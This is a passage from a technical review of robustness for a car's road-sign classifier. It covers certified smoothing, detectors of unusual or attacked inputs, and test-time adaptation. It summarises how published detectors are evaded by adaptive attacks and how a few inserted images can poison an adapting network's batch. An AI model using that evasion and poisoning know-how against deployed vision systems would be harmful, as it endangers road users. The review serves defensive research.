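| Noise, pixelation, JPEG | 0.435 | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.567 |
| Blur, elastic transformation | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.228 | 0.387 |
| Fog, frost, snow, brightness, contrast | 0.301 | 0.384 | 0.155 | 0.239 |

On ImageNet, the noise-trained network lost about three-quarters of its average certified radius under weather, brightness and contrast changes. Networks built to handle these corruptions without certificates kept high accuracy, so the corruptions were not too hard. Yin and colleagues had found the same weakness to low-frequency changes in noise-trained networks without smoothing.

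FourierMix helped in every group, but it did not remove the weakness. On ImageNet, most of the improvement came from rewarding consistent predictions. Adding a similar reward to plain noise training raised the average radius over all 15 corruptions from 0.256 to 0.395, compared with 0.397 for FourierMix.

Certified robustness holds up better under some other shifts. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) found that certificates from smoothing carried over to image domains absent from training. Networks trained on deformed images in one domain were also robust to the same deformations in another. This is consistent with the losses in fog, because training had already included the kind of deformation used in testing.

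Smoothing handles sensor noise more easily than any other accidental change. Independent uniform noise of up to 8/255 has a standard deviation of about 0.018. Adding it to smoothing noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 raises the total to only about 0.251, so the vote hardly changes. Over a CIFAR-10 image, this sensor noise has an L2 length of about 1.0, which is larger than most certified radii, so the protection comes from the voting rather than the certificate.

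### What certification would cost the sign recogniser

For signs of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 4/255 in every value has an L2 length of 0.87. Smoothing with a σ of 0.5 would certify a label against this change if at least 96% of noisy copies got that label. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures need a larger L2 radius but also tolerate stronger noise, so higher resolution does not rule out certification. For proof, the engineers would still have to accept a target below 80%. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified only 35.5% of images at a radius of 1.0 with their best network.

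Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, too long for a moving car. Voting on 100 copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds. The system gave no answer on 12% of pictures with 100 copies and on 4% with 1,000. An attacker can also cause this by pushing the vote close to a tie. The engineers could compute certificates on test signs in advance and use only the vote on the road. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast, but its method replaces the network with a linear approximation near each input. The engineers should check that the proof accounts for the approximation error before relying on the paper's figures.

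A Lipschitz network is more practical in a moving car because it produces an answer and a certified radius in one pass. The car could use the map's speed limit whenever the radius is too small. The engineers would have to add weather augmentation, measure certified accuracy on foggy signs as well as clear ones, and decide whether the proof is worth misreading some signs on an ordinary day.

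## Detecting altered inputs and declining to answer

A system can decline to answer when it has no certificate for an input, or on weaker evidence, such as a score for how unusual the input looks. Engineers can add a detector based on such a score to an already trained network. Detectors work well on unfamiliar objects and on attackers who do not expect them, but most fail against attackers who know how they work. A detector that rejects whatever looks unusual may also discard foggy pictures that the network reads correctly.

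### The procedure and its measures

Sayyed and colleagues describe a common procedure for detecting attacks, and detectors of out-of-distribution inputs follow it too:

1. Find a property that differs between ordinary and altered inputs, such as how far the network's internal values are from those of the training images.
2. Turn that property into a single score.
3. Choose a threshold on held-out data, and reject every input whose score is on the wrong side of it.

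Researchers often report the share of bad inputs that a detector catches when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. Another common measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen bad input than to a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

### Looking at the input, the internal values or the output

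Sayyed and colleagues group detectors by whether they examine the input itself, the network's internal values or its output. The two research fields have developed separate methods in each group, often from similar ideas.

Both fields use generative models to judge whether an input picture resembles clean data. In 2019, Joan Serrà and colleagues used them to detect out-of-distribution inputs, correcting for each picture's complexity. In 2023, Shuhai Zhang and colleagues used a diffusion model to detect attacks. Their score separated attacked from clean images perfectly, even for attacks they had not prepared for, but it could not distinguish an attack from random noise. For stickers and other patches, a method called Jedi looks for areas with unusually high entropy, meaning their pixel values are hard to predict, and fills them in from the surroundings.

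At the output, the simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016 for out-of-distribution inputs:

MSP(x) = highest probability that the network gives any label

A low value is suspicious. Softmax, the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities, uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 10, 2 and 1 therefore give the same top probability, 99.95%, as scores of 3, −5 and −6. The energy score, from Weitang Liu and colleagues in 2020, keeps the overall level:

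E(x) = −log Σ over labels c of exp(z_c)

Here z_c is the score for label c. The energy is about −10 in the first case and −3 in the second, and a higher energy is more suspicious. In 2019, Kevin Roth and colleagues looked for attacks by adding noise to the input and measuring how the scores changed. They found that, apart from the wrong label the network gave them, attacked images lay closest to their original class, so the score changes could sometimes be used to recover the correct label.

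Between input and output, a detector can compare an image's internal values with those of training images. In 2017, Reuben Feinman and colleagues used kernel density to detect attacks. With a Gaussian kernel, the score is

KD(x) = (1/N) · Σ over training images xᵢ of the predicted class of exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / 2σ² )

where φ(x) is the list of values in the last hidden layer, N is the number of training images in that class, and σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. If an attacked picture of a "stop" sign gets the label "give way" but its internal values are far from those of real give-way signs, the density is low. The method works poorly when the attack moves the picture close to the new class. Detectors of out-of-distribution inputs use similar distances, and some also limit or reshape the internal values to make unfamiliar inputs stand out.

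### One distance for new classes and attacks

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used one score for both problems. They treat the internal values of each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own centre μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that describes the clouds' spread in every direction. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

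M(x) = max over c of −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

This distance measures each deviation relative to the normal variation in that direction. Suppose one internal value normally varies by about 1 and another, independent of it, by about 10. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance if it occurs in the first value, but only 0.25 if it occurs in the second. With ordinary Euclidean distance, it would add 25 in either case.

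Classifying images by the nearest cloud was about as accurate as using the network's own output. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) takes this as support for the Gaussian assumption, but the result is weak evidence that the assumption holds at the edges of the clouds, where a detector has to decide whether to reject an input.

Lee and colleagues improved the basic score in two ways. They changed each test image slightly in the direction that raised its score, which widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. They also combined scores from several layers in a weighted sum. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they measured the percentage of house-number pictures from the SVHN dataset that each method detected while accepting 95% of familiar images. The detection rate was 32.5% with the maximum softmax probability, 54.5% with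 the basic Mahalanobis score, and 96.4% with the full method.

The layer weights come from a small classifier trained on normal and abnormal inputs, so the developer needs some anomalies in advance. Lee and colleagues compared weights tuned on the same kind of unfamiliar image used in the test with weights tuned on fast-gradient-sign attacks, which anyone can generate. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images detected using a 34-layer ResNet. LSUN is a dataset of scene photographs.

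| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax probability | Mahalanobis, tuned on these images | Mahalanobis, tuned on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 32.5 | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 45.4 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 20.3 | 91.9 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8 | 90.9 | 56.6 |

On CIFAR-100, the method lost much of its benefit when tuned on the wrong anomalies. It also detected attacks. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC against a Carlini and Wagner attack that searches for small L2 changes was 95.8% when tuned on that attack and 93.9% when tuned on the fast gradient sign method. The same switch in tuning lowered its AUROC from 91.6% to 78.1% against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest harmful change. Detecting anomalies and detecting attacks use the same formula but need different weights. None of these attacks was designed to fool the detector.

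The Mahalanobis score also did poorly in later tests on new classes that resemble the known ones. Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, compared several detectors for an ImageNet network. On pictures of textures, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 82.8% for the maximum softmax probability. On classes chosen to resemble ImageNet's, it scored 52.2%, barely better than guessing, and the softmax probability scored 72.5%. For a sign recogniser, the second test is more realistic, because an unfamiliar input on the road may well be a foreign sign or a sign on an advertisement.

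### How many good inputs a threshold loses

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when bad inputs are rare. Suppose a fleet of cars photographs a million signs, of which 1,000 are bad. The detector's scores for each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for ordinary signs and 3 for bad ones. The AUROC is then 98.3%, about as good as Lee and colleagues' best results on CIFAR-100.

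| Ordinary signs accepted | Bad signs caught | Ordinary signs rejected | Share of rejections that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 912 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 99% | 750 | 9,990 | 7.0% |
| 99.9% | 464 | 999 | 31.7% |

At the usual setting, which accepts 95% of ordinary signs, the system rejects about 55 ordinary signs for every bad one it catches. Raising that share to 99.9% removes nearly all the false alarms, but the detector then misses more than half of the bad signs. The 50,000 false alarms at the 95% setting may be tolerable if the car responds by using the map's speed limit, which does little harm, but handing control to the driver that many times would make the system useless.

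The right threshold also depends on how often bad inputs occur. Engineers can estimate the rate of unfamiliar signs from recorded journeys, but they can't reliably predict the rate of attacks from past attacks, because a determined attacker can change it.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

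- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that the system has a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its developers trained it, but not its parameters. This attacker trains a copy and makes a transfer attack from it.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker makes a white-box attack on the classifier and detector together.

Even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their creators had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests had. Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

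One of the detectors was a second network trained to separate clean from attacked images. On MNIST it caught 98% of attacks by someone unaware of it. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into one imaginary classifier with an extra label, "attack". The score for this label was

(d + 1) · (highest score of any real label)

where d is the detector's output, which is positive for a suspicious image. If the highest real score is 8 and d is 0.5, "attack" scores 12 and wins. If the attacker lowers d to −0.5, it scores 4 and loses. An ordinary attack on this combined classifier, aimed at a wrong label, therefore has to fool both networks. It succeeded every time, with changes averaging an L2 length of 2.31, compared with 2.05 without the detector. On CIFAR-10, the increase was under 5%.

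Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious choice of loss often makes a detector look much stronger than it is. They chose a combination whose scores stay in a similar range because this makes the search easier. More generally, a detector looks for a side effect of known attacks, such as low density or unusual activations, so an attacker who can cause the error without that side effect can evade it.

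### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detecting an attack seems easier than finding the correct label, since the system only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is small if computing time does not matter. Suppose that, for a given image, a detector accepts the clean version with its correct label and, for every change of size up to ε, either rejects the result or labels it correctly. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2:

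1. Run the detector on the input, which an attacker may have altered. If the detector accepts it, return the label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search every image within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

The search always finds an image because the detector accepts the clean original, which is within ε/2 of the input. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the input, and therefore within ε of the original. The detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance of the original, so the returned label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

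Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that withstands changes of up to ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. It also rejects some clean images, so its clean accuracy may be no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy. For the sign recogniser, a network with 80% robust accuracy at 4/255 could in principle become a detector that withstands changes of 8/255 on the same 80% of signs.

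Tramèr used the result to check the claims of 14 published detectors. For each one, he subtracted the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100% to get a lower limit on its claimed accuracy, then compared this with the accuracy of the best classifier at half the bound. Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Lee and colleagues' results, for example, implied at least 81% accuracy at 10/255, while the best classifier then available scored 59%. The 2026 record on CIFAR-10 is still only 75.28%, for smaller changes of up to 8/255. The likely explanation is that most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

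Passing this check is not strong evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' detector passed it, even though Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already broken the detector with an adaptive attack in 2020.

The proof does not give engineers a usable classifier, because searching every nearby image is impractical for a neural network. A detector could therefore, in theory, succeed where every fast classifier fails. Tramèr considers this unlikely because a shortage of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does, and the conversion needs no extra data. The proof also requires a true distance, in which two changes of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The size of a sticker, measured as one block of altered pixels, lacks this property, so the result does not apply to detectors for stickers.

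Results for detectors with proven guarantees closely match the theory. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered was correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images under changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. Adding the option to decline roughly doubled the change that the system could withstand, which is useful but much less than many detection papers had claimed.

### Detectors trained to withstand manipulation

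An attacker can also try to fool the detector, regardless of which label the classifier gives. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) surveys work that combines attacks and unfamiliar inputs, and divides it by the attacker's target. In unified robustness, one method handles attacks on the classifier and also detects unaltered unfamiliar inputs, as Lee and colleagues' score does. In robust out-of-distribution detection, the detector must keep working when someone alters an input to fool it.

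Karunanayake and colleagues favour a single mechanism for both dangers because it is simpler to build, maintain and explain. That is a good reason to share components, but it also leaves an attacker with only one mechanism to defeat. A car's sign recogniser needs both kinds of protection, since an attacker could make an advertisement look like a familiar sign or make a real stop sign look unfamiliar so that the car ignores it.

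Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, train one network against both. They build on outlier exposure, which shows the network pictures from other classes during training and teaches it to give every label the same probability on them. HALO adds attacks on both kinds of picture. Leaving out the weights, its losses are

familiar image: L(x, y) + max over δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) + helper term

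outlier: KL( p(x) ‖ U ) + max over δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here U gives every label equal probability, and the second term in each line is the TRADES penalty. The helper term uses images perturbed twice as far and keeps the network from becoming insensitive to larger changes, which helps accuracy on clean images. In a small two-dimensional example, training with attacks on only one kind of input left the detector vulnerable to attacks on the other.

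The next table shows AUROC averaged over the six sets of unfamiliar images that Lyons Keenan and colleagues used with CIFAR-10, under attacks of up to 8/255.

| Training | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

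Outlier exposure alone was the best of the three methods when there was no attacker, but it did worse than guessing when there was one. HALO lost about five points on unaltered images but kept useful accuracy when the attacker could alter only one kind of image. It scored 48.9%, no better than guessing, when the attacker altered both kinds and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, whose classes are similar to those of CIFAR-10.

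Detection also depends on the outliers used in training. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) generates outliers close to the familiar classes. It finds words related to a class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and negative descriptions, such as "broken screw". A diffusion model then moves a noisy picture of the familiar object towards the new word or description. The method discards pictures that still match the original class, then trains on attacked versions of both the familiar and the generated images.

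On six datasets, this approach gave an average AUROC of 85.1% on unaltered images and 65.6% under a PGD attack with 1,000 steps. With ImageNet pictures as the outliers, the averages fell to 76.6% and 36.5%, and with Gaussian noise they fell to 54.8% and 7.1%. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for unfamiliar objects in training. In a wider test, the average under attack was 63.5%, but it was only 14.9% on photographs of industrial defects. For road signs, useful outliers would be foreign signs, shop signs and advertisements. Damaged stop signs would be a bad choice because a car still has to stop at them.

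Atienza and colleagues aim for a guarantee instead. Their method, SPADE, measures how far each training image's internal values are from those of its neighbours in the same class. It then fits a distribution to the largest of these distances using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as floods. The system declines to answer if a new image is farther from its predicted class than nearly all training images are. For altered training images, a theorem states that, with high probability, an attack that escapes rejection must have a length of at least

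(separation between classes − rejection distance) / K

where K limits how strongly the internal values can react to the input. With a separation of 0.9, a rejection distance of 0.5 and a K of 1,024, which ten layers that can each double a distance would give, the minimum is 0.0004. That is about a tenth of one brightness level in a single pixel, so the guarantee has little practical value unless the network has a small K.

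The experiments do not make up for this weakness. SPADE was tested only against one-step attacks of up to 0.004, about one brightness level, and none of them targeted the detector. Catching 95% of these attacks on CIFAR-10 meant rejecting about 54% of ordinary images. A simpler method based on the distance to the nearest training images did equally well.

### Should a detector reject a readable foggy image?

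Fog changes a sign's appearance but not its class, so a network should ideally still recognize the sign. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, however, treat fog over a road as an out-of-distribution input that should make a car cautious. Atienza and colleagues note that "out-of-distribution" has no agreed definition, and that people can usually name the object in an unusual picture even when a network cannot. A detector's score on a benchmark of new classes therefore does not show how it will respond to fog.

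A better basis for declining is the chance of an error. Suppose that misreading a sign is 20 times as bad as declining to read it. The car should then decline when the chance of an error is above 1 in 20. In light fog, where the network misreads 2% of signs, answering for 1,000 signs produces 20 errors. These are as bad as 400 refusals, so answering is better than declining all 1,000. In thick fog, where the network misreads 15%, the 150 errors are as bad as 3,000 refusals, so declining is better. A detector that rejected every foggy sign would make the right choice only in thick fog.

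This rule favours scores that predict mistakes over scores that measure unfamiliarity. The maximum softmax probability is a natural choice if it matches the network's real accuracy in fog, and training with AugMix or small attacks brings the two closer. But this score does not protect against an attacker, who can make the network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Detectors built for attacks have the opposite problem of rejecting inputs that the network would read correctly. Shuhai Zhang and colleagues' score, for example, may reject such inputs when signs are noisy, because it could not tell attacks from noise.

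The engineers should therefore separate recognising fog from declining to answer. A fog warning can slow the car while the network continues to read signs, and the system can use the map instead when the estimated chance of an error is too high. They should set the rejection threshold on a realistic mix of clear, foggy and noisy signs, and report how many correctly read signs it rejects under each condition. Accepting more foggy signs may make attacks harder to detect, so they should also repeat the adaptive attack on the classifier and detector together after every change to the threshold.

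Improving the classifier can reduce the need for these compromises. Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite work by Sagar Vaze and colleagues showing that networks with higher accuracy on familiar classes tend to be better at detecting new ones. If a network reads more foggy signs correctly, the detector needs to reject fewer of them.

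## Adjusting the network while it is in use

A detector can detect a change in the weather, but it doesn't adjust the classifier. Test-time adaptation does, using the unlabelled inputs that arrive while the classifier is in use. Despite its name, diffusion-driven adaptation changes the image rather than the network. Updating the network greatly improves performance on corrupted images and takes little computation. It has done little against attacks, and it creates a new vulnerability when a batch contains inputs from several people.

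### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

Once in use, a network with batch normalisation usually takes the mean and standard deviation of each internal value from its training data. These numbers no longer match the internal values if fog has shifted them.

Suppose one channel outputs 4 for a speed-limit sign and 8 for a stop sign in clear weather, and the stored mean and standard deviation are 6 and 2. Normalisation turns these outputs into −1 and +1. In fog, the channel outputs 9 and 10, which the stored values turn into 1.5 and 2.0, so both signs look like stop signs to the later layers. Normalising with the foggy pair's own mean of 9.5 and standard deviation of 0.5 gives −1 and +1 again, and requires no labels.

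A few images give unreliable statistics, so Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blend the stored and new values:

μ = (N·μₛ + n·μₜ) / (N + n)  σ² = (N·σₛ² + n·σₜ²) / (N + n)

Here μₛ and σₛ come from training, μₜ and σₜ come from n test images, and N sets the weight of the training values. If 16 foggy images have the statistics in the example and N is also 16, the blended mean is 7.75 and the standard deviation is about 1.46. The channel's outputs then become 0.86 and 1.54, so the correction is only partial.

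The next table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, as the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Training | No adaptation | Batches of 8 images | Thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 48.6 | 50.7 |
| Learned noise | 50.4 | 56.1 | 58.0 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 56.3 | 59.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1 | 62.2 | 64.5 |

Adaptation adds to the gains from augmentation. Adapting on 32 images gives most of the benefit. Even a single image helped when the training statistics were given enough weight, lowering the ordinary network's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 71.4%.

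The method depends on the images in a batch sharing a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues mixed the types and severities of corruption, adaptation lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Adaptation also did not help networks pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and raised the largest one's mean corruption error from 45.7% to 47.3%.

### Minimising entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go further and train the network on its own predictions. They use the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when the network is unsure:

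H = −Σ over labels c of p_c · log p_c

With two labels, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. On corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy are more often right, so confidence can partly stand in for the missing labels. For each batch, Tent works as follows:

1. Recompute the normalisation statistics from the batch and classify the images.
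2. Compute the gradient of the average entropy with respect to the scale and shift that follow each normalisation step.
3. Adjust those scales and shifts to lower the entropy, and use them for the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and all the other weights stay frozen. When Wang and colleagues updated every weight, the network never did better than the unadapted one.

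On ImageNet-C, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone. It beat Rusak and colleagues' learned-noise training on every type of corruption except noise, including fog and low contrast, where training on noise is weak. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the error rate fell from 40.8% without adaptation to 17.3% with recomputed statistics and 14.3% with Tent.

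A network's confidence is a poor guide for adjusting it when most of its predictions are wrong to begin with. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and adjusting it with Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%.

### Small batches, skewed classes and long drift

These gains come from large batches with a good mixture of classes. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that adaptation can fail or do harm when batches are small, classes are unevenly represented or different types of corruption are mixed. The paper identifies batch normalisation as a main cause. Adaptation was more stable in networks that normalise each image separately.

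*Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) reports that, on one dataset, the accuracy of methods that rely on batch statistics fell almost to the level of random guessing at the smallest batch sizes.

*Skewed classes.* Suppose every image in a clear-weather batch shows a stop sign, so the channel in the earlier example outputs 8 each time. The batch mean is then 8, and subtracting it leaves zero, which erases the evidence that these are stop signs. A car waiting at a junction could easily produce such a batch. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) reports that under strong class skew, the accuracy of DeYO, a recent adaptation method, fell below 20% on CIFAR-100-C.

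*Long drift.* A network can minimize entropy by giving every image the same label with full confidence. Niu and colleagues found that noisy images with large gradients can push a network towards this collapse. *RDumb* (2023) describes long runs in which accuracy improves early and then collapses, and proposes resetting the network to its original weights at fixed intervals. This works because the adaptation method it uses adapts quickly from those weights. But accuracy drops right after each reset, and *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that one fixed interval is unlikely to suit every case.

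### How a few inputs can spoil a whole batch

An ordinary network classifies each image separately, so an altered image affects only its own label, but with batch adaptation it can also change the labels of unaltered images. In the foggy example, suppose the channel's outputs for nine images have a mean of 9.5, and an attacker adds a tenth image with an output of 29.5. The batch mean rises to 11.5 and the standard deviation to about 6. The outputs 9 and 10 become −0.42 and −0.25, so the channel's values for the two signs are almost the same.

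*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) turns this into an attack on six adaptation methods, including Tent. The attacker knows the network's weights before each update, can see the other images in the batch and can insert a few more. They compute the statistics that the whole batch would produce, measure the loss on someone else's image, and use the gradient to adjust the pixels of the inserted images.

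Ten malicious images in a batch of 200 from ImageNet-C made the network assign a chosen wrong label to a chosen victim image in at least 92.8% of trials, whichever method was in use, and in 98.7% of trials against Tent. Attacks on CIFAR-10-C were harder, succeeding in 83% to 93% of trials even with 40 malicious images. In an attack on the whole batch, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the other ImageNet-C images from 48% to 79% when the system only recomputed its statistics.

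The inserted images need not look strange. The attack almost always succeeded with 32 images changed by at most 8/255. Wu and colleagues also hid the attack in artificial fog, and with 20 such images it succeeded in 72% to 84% of trials on foggy batches.

This attacker knows a lot. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that a realistic attacker would have neither the current weights nor other users' images. But an attacker who knows less can still do damage. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) made malicious inputs on substitute networks and used them to degrade four adaptation methods, again including Tent. The networks later recovered, but the paper considers the temporary loss large enough to cause a safety incident.

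Wu and colleagues' remedies helped but did not solve the problem. Starting from an adversarially trained network cut the attack's success rate by about 80% with eight malicious images, but attacks with 32 still succeeded more than 70% of the time. When the adversarially trained network also gave the training statistics a weight of 0.6 in the blend, attacks with 20 malicious images succeeded about 20% of the time, and the network lost little accuracy on corrupted images. AugMix and DeepAugment hardly helped.

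### Adaptive defences offered against attacks

Wang and colleagues suggested that adaptation might also help counter attacks, but entropy minimisation alone is unlikely to do so. If an attack has caused the network to assign a probability of 95% to a wrong label, the entropy is only 0.20, and lowering it further makes the network more certain of the error.

Other researchers designed adaptive defences specifically against attacks. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined nine of these defences, two that adjust the network and seven that adjust the input. They wrote an adaptive attack for each where possible. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for six of the nine, at a perturbation size of 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

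| Defence | What it adjusts | Original result | New result | Same network, no defence | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that solves a differential equation | Network | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Corrections to internal values, at 2/255 | Network | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Hedge Defense | Input | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | Input | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Agreement with other images | Input | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
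| Agreement between altered copies | Input | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |

Four of the nine defences made an already robust network easier to attack. The others brought at most minor improvements for much more computation.

One cause of the inflated results was that AutoAttack's software returns the clean image by default when it finds no adversarial example. The differential-equation layer had originally been tested on images that AutoAttack produced by attacking the network without the layer. Most of these "attacked" images were therefore clean. The defence's accuracy was 60.9% on AutoAttack's images but 52.2% on images from Auto-PGD, which kept its changes even when they were unsuccessful.

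The study tested two defences that adjust the network, but neither was Tent, so it is only indirect evidence about methods built to handle corrupted inputs. Engineers can still use it as the basis for a simple test, checking that the adaptive system is harder to attack than the same network with adaptation turned off.

### Vision-language models

Since 2024, much of this work has moved to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a stop sign", so a system can adapt by adjusting the phrase's numerical representation, called the prompt, without changing the image encoder.

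Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, make 64 versions of each image using AugMix. Earlier prompt tuning minimised the entropy of the average prediction over the most confident versions. That entropy is the sum of two parts:

H(average p) = average of H(p_b) + average of KL(p_b ‖ average p)

Here p_b is the prediction for version b. The KL part pulls every prediction towards the average. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 1% on the attacked original and 70% on an altered copy. The average is 35.5%, so the KL part pulls the better prediction down. R-TPT drops this part and minimises only the individual entropies. It then averages the predictions, giving more weight to versions whose features resemble those of their neighbours.

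The next table separates the effects of these steps. It gives average accuracy, in percent, over eight datasets with attacks of up to one brightness level.

| Method | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 53.2 | 2.4 |
| Prompt tuning only | 55.2 | 3.6 |
| Averaging over altered copies only | 50.6 | 41.3 |
| Averaging and prompt tuning | 53.3 | 44.3 |
| R-TPT | 53.7 | 45.8 |

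Nearly all of the protection comes from averaging, which involves no adaptation. The aircraft dataset also looks faulty. Each method, even undefended CLIP, is as accurate on it with the attack as without it, so the attack apparently had no effect there.

In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) freeze all of CLIP's weights and change the image. They noticed that slight random noise moves an attacked image's features less than a clean image's. When the features move unusually little, their method changes the pixels to push the features away from where the attack left them. This raised average accuracy over 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2% under attacks of up to 1/255. On clean ImageNet images, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4%.

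Neither result comes from an adaptive attack. Sheng and colleagues made their adversarial examples using CLIP before adaptation, reasoning that attackers would have the public model but not know the defence. Xing and colleagues made the same assumption in their main tests and acknowledge that adaptive attacks can get around test-time defences. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes this setup as the standard "white-box" test for such methods, although NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who also knows the defence. An attacker who knows about the averaging could average gradients over altered copies, as Athalye and colleagues did in 2018.

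*TAPT* (2024), another prompt-tuning defence, reports results under AutoAttack, but they may be unreliable. On one set of object photographs, a version without test-time tuning scored 61.7% under PGD and 53.2% under AutoAttack, as expected, since AutoAttack is the stronger attack. With tuning, it scored 81.0% under PGD and 81.5% under AutoAttack. This reversal would appear if the attacks had targeted the untuned model and AutoAttack had returned clean images whenever it failed.

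Newer comparisons have similar problems. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports that R-TPT raises CLIP's accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures from 0.6% to 60.0%. It also reports 37.1% for anti-adversary, although that defence only strengthens the label the network has already chosen and should almost never correct an error. Until someone attacks these systems with the adaptation included, their reported robust accuracy is only an upper limit, and the true figure may be far lower.

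### When adaptation is safe to use

The risk depends mainly on who can add images to the batch. If a server pools images from a fleet of cars, any participant can influence everyone's labels. A car that adapts only to its own camera is safer, but one sign can appear in many consecutive frames. At 30 frames a second, an altered sign in view for one second would supply 15% of a batch of 200. Someone using stickers has far less control over pixels than Wu and colleagues' attacker, but the repeated frames would also skew the mix of classes in the batch.

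The sign recogniser's engineers can avoid both problems by adapting in advance. They can run Tent on trusted recordings of foggy roads, freeze the result, and use a fog sensor to select it. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this loses little accuracy. They adapted on one set of corrupted CIFAR-100 images and tested on another, and with sets of equal size the error rate was within 0.1 points of that from adapting on the test images themselves. With a larger set for adapting, the error rate was 34.2%, compared with 37.3% when they adapted on the test images.

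If the car has to adapt on the road, several precautions reduce the risk:

- Change only the normalisation statistics, or at most the scales and shifts, and give the training statistics a large weight.
- Take one frame per sign, and skip the update when a batch is small or one label dominates it.
- Keep a read-only copy of the original weights and statistics, and start every journey from it.
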